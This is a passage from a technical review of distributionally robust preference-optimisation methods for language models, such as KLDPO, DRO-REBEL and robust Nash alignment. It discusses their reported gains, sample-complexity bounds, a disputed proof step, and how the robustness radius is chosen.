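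The most informative experiment trained Llama models on preferences from the ArmoRM reward model and tested them on Anthropic's HH dialogues, which they had not seen. The table gives the share of test pairs on which training moved the policy towards the response labelled as preferred in the dataset.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
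| DRO-REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| DRO-REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The KL ball added 2.0 to 2.6 points to each method. As with Dr. DPO's gains in accuracy, a change in the effective β can't fully explain these gains. They are not large compared with the reported uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points per figure. The measure also doesn't assess text that the models write, because the dataset supplies both responses.

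### A ball around the preferences themselves

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a reward. Its goal is a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any rival policy, which makes sense even when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The adversary chooses the rival and changes the probability that people prefer one response to another. For each prompt, the KL divergences between the changed and original probabilities, summed over all pairs of responses, may not exceed ρ. A KL penalty with coefficient β keeps both the policy and its rival near the same reference policy.

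In this game the KL penalty directly limits part of the worst case, because it penalises extreme rivals. Ahmed and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a penalty of τ per unit of divergence. Their convergence proof requires βτ to be at least 1/4, so the two coefficients cannot be chosen independently. This condition ensures that the two penalties together outweigh the mutual reinforcement between changes in the rival and changes in the preferences.

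The condition is restrictive when β is small. The first experiment by Ahmed and colleagues uses β = 0.05, which requires τ to be at least 5. The general bound on the error from replacing the ambiguity set's constraint with a penalty is ρ times the lowest permitted τ. At ρ = 0.2 this bound is 1, which is the entire range of a win rate. An additional assumption removes this error, but Ahmed and colleagues state that their experiments don't verify the guarantees.

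The benefit of robustness also varied with β. In a test with film reviews, it was largest at β = 0.05. At much lower values the ordinary policy was already nearly deterministic, and at high values both the ordinary and robust policies stayed almost uniform.

### The cost in data

A robust policy may need more data, because training has to estimate the worst case as well as the average. Xu and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each response's probability. They bound the distance between the parameters learned from n comparisons and those learned from unlimited data. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) for plain DPO and as n^(−1/4) for KLDPO, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons with DPO and 16 times as many with KLDPO.

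KLDPO's bound also contains the constant exp(L/τ_min), where L is the largest possible loss and τ_min is the lowest temperature the adversary may use. L is at least ln 2, the loss when the model scores both responses in a pair equally. The constant is therefore at least 10⁶⁰ at the temperature of 0.005 used in the Llama runs, but can be as low as 2 at τ = 1. The number of comparisons needed for a given bound grows in proportion to this constant. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so KLDPO may do far better, but at low temperatures the theorem gives no practical assurance.

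The proof also assumes that every distribution in the ball covers every feature, meaning that the two responses in a comparison differ on it often enough to estimate its effect. If a feature varies in a fraction f of the comparisons, the adversary can remove all those comparisons at a divergence of log(1/(1 − f)). At ρ = 0.1, each feature must therefore vary in more than 9.5% of the comparisons. If each comparison varied only one feature, the model could have at most ten features. A larger ball gives more protection but raises this threshold, so the theory covers fewer models.

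Sahu and Wells object to a step in Xu and colleagues' proof. The proof shows that the measured robust loss is close to the true one for any parameters and temperature fixed in advance, then applies this result to the parameters and temperature that training selects. But training selects them using the same data that the loss is measured on, so it favours values whose measured loss happens to be low. A valid argument has to bound the error for all parameters and temperatures at once. Sahu and Wells give such an argument for their own method and obtain the same n^(−1/4) rate, with an added dependence on the number of features d.

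The earlier bound depends on d through the coverage constant, although it appears to be independent of d. The constant can't exceed 4/d when the feature vectors have length at most 1, so with 1,000 features it is at most 0.004.

The main theoretical result for DRO-REBEL is a faster rate. With a KL ball, its parameter error is provably about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which matches ordinary training. The improvement comes from analysing how the objective behaves near its minimum. The theorem needs coverage for every distribution in the ball at every update. Coverage can fail as the policy becomes more certain, because its two samples are then often the same response. The temperature must also stay away from zero, and the rewards must contain some noise, so that the losses vary enough to determine the adversary's best temperature.

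Sahu and Wells conclude that robustness has no statistical cost in their setting. This is true of the rate, but the constant still grows exponentially with the largest loss divided by the lowest temperature. That loss grows with 1/η². At η = 0.01, even a parameter bound of 1 allows a squared error of 640,000 in their analysis. It is unclear whether the faster rate holds for KLDPO. Sahu and Wells claim it in their introduction, but in their conclusion they only conjecture that a similar analysis would work for DPO-based objectives.

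All these results concern how well training finds the best policy for a given ball. They don't show that future users lie inside it.

### Choosing the radius

Developers set the radius or temperature by trial and error. Xu and colleagues report temperatures from 0.005 to 5 but give no rule for choosing among them. Jin and colleagues use the same radius for mathematics and code, although the models and data differ. Ahmed and colleagues write that users or domain experts generally choose the radius, and suggest using concentration inequalities when the uncertainty comes from a limited sample.

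If the ambiguity set only needs to cover sampling error, its radius ρ can be very small. For small ρ, the robust loss exceeds the average loss by about √(2ρ) standard deviations, so it matches a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the average loss when ρ is about 1.35/n, where n is the sample size. For the 256 responses in a KL-DRTO batch, this gives 0.005, the same order of magnitude as the 0.01 that Jin and colleagues chose. For a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, it gives about 0.00002, whereas covering a shift from annotators who favour sympathy nine to one to an evenly split population requires a radius of 0.51.

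No KL ball around the dataset is large enough to contain the true population, even if the users are exactly like the annotators, because that population includes prompts and responses that the dataset lacks.

A robust policy can do worse than an ordinary one if its training radius is much larger than the actual shift. Ahmed and colleagues tested policies on 60 small games with three responses each. When the training radius matched the size of the shift, the robust policy had a better worst case than the ordinary one in every game. But a policy trained at a radius of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary policy in all 60 games when evaluated at 0.05, and in three quarters of them at 0.10.

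With language models, the best radius depended on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts and had three outside models compare its summaries with those of a non-robust version.

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Gemma-4 as judge | Nemotron-3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

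The figures are the robust model's win rates. The best-scoring radius differs between judges, and a developer who doesn't know who the future users will be has no obvious way to choose a judge.

Evidence about the users can narrow the choice of radius. If a survey finds that 70% of them want practical help, compared with 10% of the annotators, the divergence on that question is 1.03. When such questions make up 5% of the prompts, the radius must be at least 0.05 to include this shift, and more if the users differ in other ways. But a developer with that survey could instead reweight the records to match the users' answers. This would train the policy for the surveyed population, whereas an ambiguity set of the same radius also makes the policy guard against shifts in the opposite direction.
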